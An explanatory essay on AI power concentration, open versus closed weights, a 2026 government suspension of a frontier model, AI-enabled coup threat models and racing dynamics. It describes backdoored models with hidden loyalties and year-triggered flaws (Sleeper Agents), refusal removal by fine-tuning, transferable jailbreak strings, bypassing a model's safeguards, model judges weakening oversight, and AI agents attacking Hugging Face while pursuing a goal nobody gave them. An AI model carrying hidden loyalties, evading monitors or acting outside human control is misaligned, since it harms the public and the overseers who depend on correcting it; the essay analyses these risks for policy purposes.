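A developer can no longer control a model after publishing its weights, but may still be able to trace what happens to it. Users have already published thousands of open-weight models altered to stop refusing requests. If researchers could identify the original model each one came from, sites such as Hugging Face could find dangerous versions more easily, and investigators could trace the model used in an attack.

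Developers can hide a distinctive pattern, or watermark, in a model's weights, but fine-tuning the model, compressing it or merging it with another can erase the watermark. Researchers can also compare two sets of weights statistically to see whether one descends from the other. This takes little computation for a single pair, but mapping a site like Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons. The method also fails if someone distils the original into a new model, because the new weights bear no direct relation to the old ones.

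Casper and colleagues describe sixteen such unsolved problems in all, including how to test thousands of modified models and which kinds of tampering a developer should test for. They doubt that companies have much reason to work on them, since even a good safeguard will fail against a determined enough attacker. They checked the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families of 2025. Six mentioned choosing training data for safety, and one, the gpt-oss report, described tests of hostile fine-tuning. None mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release or ways of tracing copies.

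A developer may have taken measures that its report doesn't mention, and practice has changed since then. Z.ai's report on GLM-4.5 was among those that mentioned none of these measures, but a year later the company delayed GLM-5.3 to test its safeguards.

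## How control over closed and open models concentrates power

Many of the safer ways to release a model, such as vetted access or removable modules, leave the complete version with its developer. That makes misuse harder, but it also gives the developer power over everyone who depends on the model. A developer that publishes the weights gives up most of its power over that model, but publication has much less effect on who owns the chips that run it or who can afford to train the next one.

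### What the holder of the weights can do

A developer that keeps its model's weights private decides who can use the model. Anthropic, for instance, gave Mythos 5 only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing. It did this for security reasons, but the choice also determined which companies could search their own software for flaws with the best tool available. A developer can also exclude whole countries. In September 2025, Anthropic extended its ban on customers in China to majority Chinese-owned companies elsewhere.

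The developer can also see what its customers do. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) concedes that keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days carries "real costs". Some customers have good reason to dislike this, because requests to a coding assistant contain details of unreleased products, and requests from a law firm or a ministry may contain plans that its opponents would pay for. A contract can forbid the developer from exploiting such material, but the customer has few ways to check whether it complies.

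A developer can change a model's behaviour for every user within minutes by editing the system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer's software adds to each conversation. Willison (2026) quotes a system prompt from August in which Anthropic told Claude to confirm the facts of a politically awkward event in the company's own history and to describe the politics fairly without offering an opinion. Those instructions seem reasonable, but the same mechanism can serve other purposes. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in response to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had changed the prompt without authorisation, and it started publishing Grok's prompts. A developer can also shift a model's opinions through further training, which outsiders would find harder to detect than a new prompt.

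Finally, a developer can use models it hasn't released, such as the three in Anthropic's December charts. Its staff can run these models without the filters that customers get. If such a model gives better advice on lobbying, investment or AI research, only the company benefits unless it chooses to share the advice.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A developer can withdraw a closed model, and a government can force it to. The American government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 three days after its release.

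| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | The US government bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic cuts off all users |
| 13 June | Z.ai gives its paying subscribers access to GLM-5.2 |
| 16 June | Z.ai publishes GLM-5.2's weights |
| 26 June | The US government lets a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
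| 30 June | The US government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. It used export control law, which governs the sale of sensitive technology abroad, and it covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, the company disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

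Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic repeated the test on other models, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the exploit code. If that is right, the bypass gave attackers no new capability. But according to Sivesind (2026) in *Alert*, David Sacks, who made the administration's case in public, blamed Anthropic for declining to fix the problem on the government's terms.

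The two sides settled after about two weeks of talks. The government first cleared roughly 100 American organisations to use Mythos 5, including federal agencies and companies that run critical infrastructure. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the controls ended after coordination with Anthropic, according to GovConWire. The public had been without Fable 5 for 19 days, and got back a slightly more restrictive version. During that time, the government decided who could use a private company's model and influenced how the model behaved, without holding the weights.

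The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls to restrict access to frontier models. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block an unsafe release, but wants a law with clear and transparent procedures. The letter Anthropic received gave no details of the danger.

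Z.ai published GLM-5.2 into this gap. It could not have trained the model in response, but it took advantage of the timing by promising "no regional limits, technical access without borders" in the model card, which SemiAnalysis quotes. Sivesind dates the weights to 13 June, but only subscribers got access that day. Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* dates the weights to 16 June. Willison (2026) found in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* that nine companies were hosting the model by 17 June. By then, ordering Z.ai to withdraw the model could not have taken it off the market.

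GLM-5.2 could perhaps replace what customers had lost for a lot of programming. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* compares its work as an agent to that of Opus 4.8. Sivesind treats GLM-5.2 as a match for Mythos at finding security flaws, citing a test by the security company Semgrep on which GLM-5.2 scored about 39% and Claude Code 32% to 37%. But the test covers only one kind of flaw, which lets a user open other people's records by changing a number in a request, and the scores he compares it with are for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, rather than for Mythos. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored less than a third as much as Mythos 5. Customers who had lost Fable could also move to Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. The episode shows that people can lose a closed model overnight, but it is much weaker evidence that an open model will be available to do the same job.

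### How a small group could use AI to take power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how the people who control the most advanced AI could use it to take over a country, which would be far worse than losing a model for 19 days. The paper considers future systems that would outperform the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers. The people best placed to attempt a takeover are the heads of AI projects, heads of state and senior officers.

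*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) starts from a weakness of every ruler so far: they need other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can leak a plan and workers can strike. Coups often depend on what these people expect each other to do. The paper draws on the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who studied coups as problems of coordination inside armies. A unit is more likely to obey the plotters if they visibly appear to be in control, because few officers want to end up on the losing side.

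AI could remove this obstacle if it replaced the people. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems take over work in the army, the civil service and the AI companies themselves. Militaries may be cautious about autonomous weapons, but fear of falling behind a rival pushes them to hurry.
2. A few people get exclusive use of the best systems. Once AI does most AI research, the leading project may pull far ahead, and its chiefs can restrict the newest model to themselves on grounds of security.
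3. Those people make the systems loyal to them. A head of state might do this openly, by insisting that military AI put his commands first. The head of an AI company might do it secretly, by having his AI researchers build a hidden loyalty into the next model, which then builds it into the one after that.
4. The systems act. They might control enough drones and robots to seize the capital, or they might hack the ones the army already has. Historically, plotters have succeeded with a few battalions when they could keep the rest of the army out of it.
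5. The new rulers stay. Strikes lose much of their force when machines can do the strikers' jobs, and AI can monitor the population for signs of resistance.

Researchers have built a crude version of the hidden loyalty in the third step. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. It would be much harder to keep such behaviour hidden through several generations of models, each tested by people looking for it, and the experiment doesn't show that anyone could.

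An elected leader could also seize power without military force, by using AI to find legal loopholes, produce propaganda and track opponents while the constitution nominally remains in effect. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* points out that democracies now decline more often through this kind of gradual expansion of executive power than through classic coups. The gradual route requires less advanced technology because it needs no robot soldiers, and existing models can already do some of these tasks.

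The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, the notes to an interview with Davidson, puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup at 10% over the next 30 years. This can only be a judgement, because no such coup has ever happened, and the record of ordinary coups is a poor guide if the main thing that stopped them disappears.

### Proposed checks, and how well they might hold

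Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar ask developers to write rules that stop a model from helping anyone stage a coup, including the company's own chief executive. They propose that outside auditors check models for secret loyalties and that strict security keep insiders from tampering with training. Companies should also disclose what their models can do and how they use their compute, and share their best capabilities with several independent groups so that no small circle has exclusive access. They say governments should buy military AI from more than one supplier, make sure that no one person commands enough of it to stage a coup, and avoid merging AI development into a single national project.

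The people who administer these rules are often the people the rules are meant to restrain. Developers commonly train versions of a model that refuse nothing, for use in testing, and a chief executive with access to such a version could bypass the rules. A company could reduce this risk by training these versions only for particular tests and deleting them afterwards. The three researchers concede that a determined leader might dismantle many of the checks. They reply that nobody inside a company can end outside oversight on their own, and that a leader may never seriously consider seizing power unless there is an obvious opportunity.

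Checks on power can also be misused. A president could use a campaign against AI coups to install allies at the head of every AI company, which would make a coup more likely.

The political scientist Erica De Bruin found that coups fail more often where a ruler has divided armed power between the army and separate forces, but that creating a new force can itself provoke a coup attempt. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* applies the idea of dividing power to computing, where it argues that division helps only if no single coalition can disable every means of recovery. Suppose an army buys models from three suppliers so that it can switch if one turns out to be disloyal. If all three models run in the same company's data centres, whoever controls those data centres controls all three, so the extra suppliers add little protection.

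The more basic objection is that concentration isn't the same as tyranny. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment must explain why the usual means of correction would fail. Davidson and his co-authors explain that courts and elections work only while enough people carry out their decisions, and that AI would replace those people. This is their strongest point. Their argument is less convincing about rivals, because other AI companies and countries have advanced models of their own and strong reasons to resist. A coup of this kind therefore needs a lead that rivals can't offset in time. The narrow leads of December 2026 leave little room for exclusive access, though faster AI research could make a lead of a few months matter much more.

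### What publishing the weights does for users

Publishing the weights ends exclusive access, at least to that model. Nobody can revoke the copies, and users can undo the developer's choices by training the model further, whereas customers who dislike a closed model's political answers can only complain or leave. In February 2025, for example, the American search company Perplexity took DeepSeek's R1, which avoided subjects that the Chinese government censors, trained it to answer questions about them, and published the result as R1 1776.

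Outsiders can also examine a published model more thoroughly, because they can run as many tests as they like and measure what happens inside the network. A hidden loyalty would still not be obvious, since they can't read a trillion numbers the way a programmer reads source code. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with the weights and training data all discovered the goal, while the fourth, which had only API access, failed. Four teams is a small sample. Most open-weight developers also publish no training data, so an ordinary user of their models would have more access than the fourth team but less than the other three.

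Publishing a model's weights also removes one of the checks against coups. Developers can train a model to refuse to help anyone seize power, but anyone with the weights and a modest budget can remove that refusal. A general could then use the model to plan a coup without the developer's consent. Whether publication makes a takeover harder or easier therefore depends on who has the other resources needed to run the model, above all hardware. If a government has a hundred thousand chips and its opponents have eight, the government can do far more with the same weights.

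### What stays concentrated

Widder, Whittaker and West (2024) made the best-known case against treating openness as a cure for concentrated power, in *Why "Open" AI Systems Are Actually Closed, and Why This Matters*. They separated AI into its ingredients, including data, human labour, software frameworks and compute, and asked which of these a company shares when it calls a model open. Openness can make a model easier to examine, reuse and extend, but it doesn't provide the chips to train another one, the workers who label data and rate answers, or a way to reach customers. The large companies even benefit from openness. Meta created PyTorch and Google created TensorFlow, the free tools most researchers used to build their models, so outsiders' work tended to fit easily into those companies' systems. Companies also used the language of openness to argue for exemptions from regulation.

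The cost of running a large model supports these claims. Willison notes that GLM-5.2 has 753 billion weights, which fill 1.51 terabytes. Sivesind writes that anyone can run it on consumer-grade hardware, but even a version compressed to half a byte per weight would need about 377 gigabytes of memory, or twelve top consumer graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each. A server with eight data-centre chips could hold the model at one byte per weight. Renting that server for a year at $4 per chip per hour costs about $280,000, which would buy about 64 billion tokens of output from the companies that host the model. Only a very heavy user, or one who values independence highly, would choose the server.

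Everyone else uses a host, which can read their requests, add its own instructions and close their accounts. Users are still better off than with a closed model, because another host can offer the same model the next day, whereas Fable 5 had only one source. But hosts need data centres too. In 2025 Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, estimated that Amazon, Microsoft and Google took more than 60% of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure. A government with authority over those three could make an open model much harder to use at scale, though it couldn't stop a well-equipped company from running its own copy.

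The ability to train a new frontier model is even harder to spread widely. Developers have published more than 150,000 adaptations of Alibaba's Qwen models and can keep them forever, but they must wait for Alibaba or one of the few other companies that train large models to release a better base model. Because an adaptation starts from the original weights, it may also inherit behaviors and gaps that its developer never noticed.

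Widder, Whittaker and West's central claim, that openness alone doesn't spread power, has held up well. They wrote before DeepSeek released R1, and their examples were mostly American. Since then, Chinese companies with far fewer chips than Google or Microsoft have become the main suppliers of open weights, so open release has moved some influence from the largest American firms to a handful of other companies, most of them in China. Openness also gives users more control. For example, a hospital using an open model can switch hosts or keep an old version running after its developer stops supporting it.

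### Different suppliers, similar mistakes

Models from many suppliers might still be less varied than they seem. Developers collect much of the same text from the internet, use similar network designs and hire some of the same firms to rate answers. Some also train on the outputs of each other's models. Models from separate companies can therefore make the same mistakes even if the companies haven't coordinated.

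In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues measured how often more than 350 models make the same mistakes. In one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that picked at random among the three wrong ones would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same design shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models made very similar errors even when their developers and designs differed.

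Part of this agreement comes from the tests themselves. Test writers include tempting wrong answers, and two people who had never met might choose the same one. Better models also get the easy questions right, so their remaining mistakes are concentrated on confusing or badly written questions. But a shared mistake harms customers whatever its cause. The study also doesn't cover the models of 2026.

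Suppose, for example, that five employers use AI tools to screen the same job applicants, and each tool wrongly rejects 10% of the suitable ones. If the tools make unrelated mistakes, all five will reject about one suitable applicant in 100,000. If all five run on one model that makes the same mistakes, they will all reject one in ten. If the tools come from different suppliers but half of each tool's mistakes come from a shared flaw, all five will still reject about one in twenty. These applicants can't turn to a competing employer that judges them differently, even though no company decided to shut them out of work.

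Shared flaws also make it less useful to have one model check another, which is how many companies supervise AI at scale. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves, and that models' mistakes become more alike as their abilities grow. Attackers can also exploit similarities between models. In 2023 Zou and colleagues searched for strings of text that would make small open models answer requests they normally refuse, and found that many of the same strings worked on closed models from OpenAI and Google. They suspected that the strings worked well on OpenAI's models partly because Vicuna, one of the open models, was trained on conversations with ChatGPT.

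A buyer who wants independence therefore has to check the base model under each product and the data used to train it, not just the number of brands. Closed developers rarely disclose either in full. With open weights the base model is usually known, so a buyer can avoid building several backup systems on the same one, such as Qwen.

### A model that a state keeps secret

Amodei argued in his July essay on Anthropic's website that the greatest danger is an authoritarian government building more powerful AI than the United States has and using it for permanent military superiority or extreme repression. He considers it irrelevant whether that country's companies publish their weights. The most dangerous model, in his view, may be one that is trained in secret, never sold or published, and "handed only to the People's Liberation Army" and China's security ministry.

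Rules about releases cannot restrict a model that its owner never releases. When a model is published, other countries can at least see roughly what its makers can do. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios it was "arrogant and foolish" for Americans to assume they have the best systems, since China may have very good ones in private. This possibility is hard to rule out because outsiders cannot examine private models.

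There are reasons to doubt that China has a secret model far ahead of everyone else's. Pukar Hamal, who runs the company SecurityPal AI, told Axios that the country lacks the most advanced chips. A secret project would compete for scarce chips with Moonshot, Alibaba and other Chinese developers, and would earn nothing from customers. But a state could quickly produce a secret model about as good as the published ones by training an existing model further on military or police data.

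Repression may not need anything better than that, because sorting messages by political opinion is much easier than finding a flaw in a browser. If a government had an AI read 5,000 tokens of messages a day from each of a billion people, it would process 5 trillion tokens a day. At $1.40 per million, the price most hosts charged in June for text sent to GLM-5.2, this would cost $7 million a day, or about $2.6 billion a year. A large state could easily pay this, and would pay less if it ran the model on its own machines.

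Open weights are therefore a little more relevant than Amodei suggests. They make little difference to China, whose government can presumably get any model it wants from companies under its authority. They matter more to a smaller dictatorship with no AI developers of its own. Without open weights, it would have to buy access from a foreign company that could see what it was doing and cut it off.

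His argument also applies to American companies. The secret Chinese model is frightening because a few people would control it and nobody else could inspect it, and American companies have unreleased models too. One of the measures he proposes, keeping advanced chips out of China, would help American developers stay ahead, which also suits Anthropic. If it worked, it would make exclusive access in the United States more likely, which is one of the conditions for the coup that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe. The two cases aren't equal, because Anthropic could publicly dispute the June order and the government withdrew it within three weeks, and a Chinese company could count on neither. American legislators could also require outside inspection of unreleased models at home. Amodei wants mandatory testing to be worldwide, though inspectors can test only the models they know about.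 He thinks China might agree to some testing because it has its own reasons to fear biological weapons.

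## How the number of developers and the openness of their work affect racing

Competition among developers makes it harder for any one of them to take control, but it also gives each of them a reason to hurry. A company that spends three more months testing a model may lose customers to one that doesn't. If the first very powerful AI gave its owner a lasting advantage, the pressure to hurry would be much stronger, and a developer might skip precautions it knew to be necessary.

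### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman turned this worry into a small mathematical model in which n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

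Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who wins when e is 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

In one example, two teams know each other's capabilities, which are 0.9 for the leader and 0.6 for the rival, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, its score (capability minus safety) is 0.3. To beat that, the rival must cut its own safety below 0.3, so winning is worth at most 0.3 to it. Losing is also worth 0.3, because the leader succeeds 60% of the time and the rival values that success at 0.5. The rival therefore has no reason to lower its safety to win, and the leader can keep its own at 0.6.

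If the rival's capability rises to 0.8, it can beat the leader's score of 0.3 with a safety level just under 0.5, and it would rather do that than lose. To stay ahead, the leader has to cut its own safety level to 0.2. The rival's higher capability therefore doubles the chance of disaster, from 40% to 80%.

In general, if the leader has safety level s and is ahead by Δ, the rival must accept a safety level of s − Δ to overtake it, and gets s(1 − e) if it stays behind. These are equal when s = Δ/e, so the leader's safety is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The table gives the resulting chance of disaster.

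| Leader's lead (Δ) | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

### More teams and more knowledge

Armstrong and colleagues also averaged over all the capabilities teams might have. The results depend on what the teams know. In the formulas below, x is the winner's capability and T is the value of μ at which the risk formula changes.

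| What each team knows | Winner's safety (at most 1) | T | Risk of disaster if μ is below T | Risk if μ is T or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | μ/(en) | en | 1 − μ/(en) | 0 |
| Only its own | x/(en − e + 1) | en − e + 1 | 1 − μn/[(n + 1)T] | T^n/[(n + 1)μ^n] |
| Every team's | Δ/e | e | 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)] | 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)] + (μ − e)^(n + 1)/[e(n + 1)μ^n] |

The maximum capability, μ, measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. Dropping every precaution gains a team one point. That is a small gain if skill can be worth ten points, but it decides the race if skill is worth almost nothing. As μ approaches 0, the teams take no precautions at all. With μ at 2, the formulas give these risks:

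| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Every team's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

In this model, disaster generally becomes more likely as the number of teams or the enmity between them increases. Adding teams can reduce the risk only when each team knows just its own capability and skill matters a lot. For example, when μ (the importance of skill) is 4 and enmity is 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five. This happens because only a team that knows it is weak takes risks, and a weak team seldom beats four others.

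Teams are safest when they don't know anyone's capability, including their own, because they can't tell when cutting corners would be worth the risk. Learning that a rival is close behind gives the leading team a reason to hurry. By this logic, the public rankings that compare frontier models every few weeks add to the danger.

The model leaves out a great deal, and its percentages aren't forecasts. It assumes a single race in which the winner takes everything, whereas the record score on Epoch AI's index has changed hands a dozen times since March 2023. It treats precautions only as something that slows a team down, although customers also pay for reliable models. It also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, but OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face even though OpenAI hadn't won the race. Armstrong and colleagues suggest refinements, such as letting enmity vary between teams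 and including uncertainty about how safe a project is. That uncertainty matters because a developer who underestimates the danger may take too few precautions even without a rival. The direction of the main effects is more dependable than the percentages, with a small lead and a hostile rival both leaving less room for caution.

### What openness does to leads and prizes

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) asked how openness would change such a race. He used "openness" mainly to mean the prompt publication of code, algorithms and research ideas. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ only in compute and data, so more of them can stay close to the front.

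A leader in a close race can't easily pause. Suppose it takes six months to design and test a way of controlling an AI after the rest of the system is finished. A developer that does this work may lose its lead to one that doesn't, and the more competitors there are, the more likely one of them will go ahead without safeguards. A close race also discourages precautions that make an AI less effective. If a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer with a large lead can use it without falling behind.

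Published weights have a similar effect. But they don't reveal how a developer made its model, so they do more to help competitors get close to the leader than to get past it.

On the other hand, sharing can make losing matter less. Developers that expect a full share of the benefits, whoever wins, have less reason to put speed before safety. In the two-team formula, openness reduces both the lead (Δ) and the enmity (e). If it halves both, the leader's safety stays the same. Openness makes the race safer only if enmity falls by a larger proportion than the lead.

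A promise to share reduces enmity only if rivals believe it. Bostrom considered a policy of being open early and closed later, which would spread the early benefits without making the final race closer. But rivals have little reason to believe a promise that a developer can reverse. Meta, OpenAI and Alibaba have all published some models while keeping more capable ones closed. Today's open releases probably narrow leads more than they reduce the prize for winning, because they come mostly from developers that are behind, while a promise to share would matter most from the leaders.

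Openness also lets outsiders check safety work. Bostrom thought this would help safety research more than capability research, because a developer gets quick feedback when its AI fails at a task but can fool itself for longer about whether the AI is safe. This benefit doesn't require publishing everything. He considered sharing safety techniques clearly good, as long as it didn't reveal too much else. He saw openness about capabilities as more mixed, since it helps society prepare but also shows rivals how close they are. He tentatively judged that losing the option to slow down was an important drawback of openness about science and code.

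### One project or several

Merging the teams would be the most direct way to end a race. A team without rivals gains nothing by rushing, and in the race model it would choose complete safety, so Armstrong and colleagues favoured encouraging groups to merge. Bostrom had another reason to want fewer independent groups. If someone could cheaply engineer an organism that devastated the environment, and defence remained too expensive, each additional group with the technology would make its release more likely.

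A merger of Western AI companies would end the race between them, but they would still be racing against China, and the merger might push China to race harder. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought found the overall balance very unclear and leaned tentatively against a merger, mainly because it would concentrate so much power in one place. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.)

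Rivals could work together in an international laboratory. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium as the world's only legal developer of advanced AI. Member states would share its benefits and ban such work everywhere else. But the race would end mainly because of the ban, and governments that could enforce it might not need the laboratory. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose restrictions without a shared laboratory. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, and would rely heavily on verification because its members don't trust each other. A shared laboratory could still make a ban easier to accept, since a country with a share in the results loses less by giving up its own project.

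Keeping several projects also has advantages. They can try different approaches to safety, and staff who dislike one company's practices can leave for another. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes how Anthropic tries to use this competition for staff to create a "race to the top". When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies often become more interested in the practice. He concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is therefore racing toward superintelligence to set a good example, when it could also set one from second place.

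Several AIs of similar ability might also restrain each other if one escaped human control. Bostrom doubted this, pointing out that competition among modern humans did little to help the other human species they once lived alongside. Open development could also make the AIs more alike, and so more likely to fail in the same way. If having many different AIs did help, a single developer could build them all and balance their abilities, though the worry about who would control that developer would remain.

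Developers could also stay separate and agree on limits. This would keep control divided and reduce the incentive to rush, provided each developer could tell whether the others were complying.

### Pacing the frontier

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,324 signatures within a week, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. They warned that automated research could advance AI faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for a slowdown, but they didn't ask for an immediate slowdown.

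The statement gives "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no company or country wants to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone may be better off if all slow down, but anyone who slows down alone loses. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the statement's wording.

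*Coordinated Pausing* proposes that if a developer's model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, that developer would stop some of its work, and the others would stop related work until suitable precautions were in place. Anthropic later called for a coordinated pause mechanism, in June 2026. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai stresses that Anthropic's proposal would depend on both American and Chinese developers taking part.

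In September Amodei argued that developers should actually slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons: AI was speeding up its own development, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a swarm of AI agents could pursue a goal nobody had given it. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, because current models are advanced enough for researchers to study how alignment fails. His plan has three steps, which need not happen in order:

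1. Companies give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where competition between them makes this legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

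Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reports that Altman promised to do the same. In the race model, knowing a rival's capability makes matters worse, but these evaluators would also show whether a rival is keeping its promises. A company that can see others taking precautions has less to fear from taking its own.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry police itself and notes that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning the race he wants to slow. A slowdown that preserved the current order would suit Anthropic well. Amodei's November essay partly meets this objection by calling for legislation, including mandatory outside testing and government power to block dangerous models. It also proposes making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve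 later ones.

Anthropic itself adopted a 14-day version as an experiment and delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). The table shows the AI Futures Project's estimates of what such measures would achieve. The first three come from *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), and the last from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026).

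| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pre-training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day waiting period for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period for every improvement | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| Limiting capabilities research to 15% of compute | Rapid self-improvement of AI | About a year |

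Postponing one training run achieves little because research continues in the meantime, whereas limiting compute slows the research. Under such a limit, companies would log what their chips were doing, and an independent auditor would check the records. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company that spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research shifts most of that to serving customers and safety work. The company could earn more in the short run, but it would invest less in its next model. Larsen and Dean aren't confident in the details, and they think a year would probably be too short to make advanced AI safe.

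### How long leaders could wait

If a leader slows down and its followers don't, they will eventually catch up. Open-weight models trail closed ones by two to ten months, depending on the test, but that is only the gap at today's pace. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, argue that the right question is how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. They separate what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, staff and data from what those developers get from the United States, for example through distillation, smuggled chips or espionage.

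Suppose a follower is four months behind the leader and normally advances at the same pace. Let h be the share of the follower's progress that doesn't depend on the leader, and p the proportion by which the leader cuts its pace. If the rest of the follower's progress slows by the same proportion, the follower gains h × p months of normal progress on the leader each month and catches up after 4/(h × p) months.

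| Leader's slowdown | Follower fully independent | Half independent | A quarter independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops completely | 4 months | 8 months | 16 months |
| Halves its pace | 8 months | 16 months | 32 months |
| Cuts its pace by a quarter | 16 months | 32 months | 64 months |

Nobody knows the true value of h. The table also assumes that the help a follower gets from the leader slows immediately, which is too optimistic for the leader. A follower can still learn from models the leader has already released, so a dependent follower could close much of the gap at its usual speed, slowing down only as it drew close. It would then find it harder to pull ahead. The leader's unreleased models would give the leader some extra time.

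A 60- to 90-day waiting period would use up about half of a four-month lead if followers kept going, and the cap on compute would use up all of it. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so it probably requires an agreement with China. He wants American companies to pause research first, to buy time and show they are serious, and to resume as slowly as they safely can if negotiations fail. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first. But according to Mowshowitz, he believes the American lead is large enough for reasonable precautions. That is plausible for a delay of a few months, but much less so for several years.

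A larger lead would allow a longer delay. In a paper on AI in 2028, Anthropic argued that tighter limits on China's access to chips and American models could give democracies a commanding lead. The Decoder reports that this lead would be 12 to 24 months, and that Anthropic expects a neck-and-neck race to erode safety standards. But Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. In the race model, increasing the lead from 0.1 to 0.3 raises the leader's safety from 0.25 to 0.75 if enmity stays at 0.4, but only to 0.38 if enmity rises to 0.8.

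Followers have a commercial reason not to slow down, since an open model that matched a stalled leader could take many of the leader's customers. They may still accept limits if their governments fear accidents or misuse. The think tank IFP recommends that the United States and China use their existing talks to write joint guidelines for rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify compliance. Any limits would need to cover both the training of new base models and large-scale further training of published models. Followers would also have to slow their training, not just delay publishing their weights.

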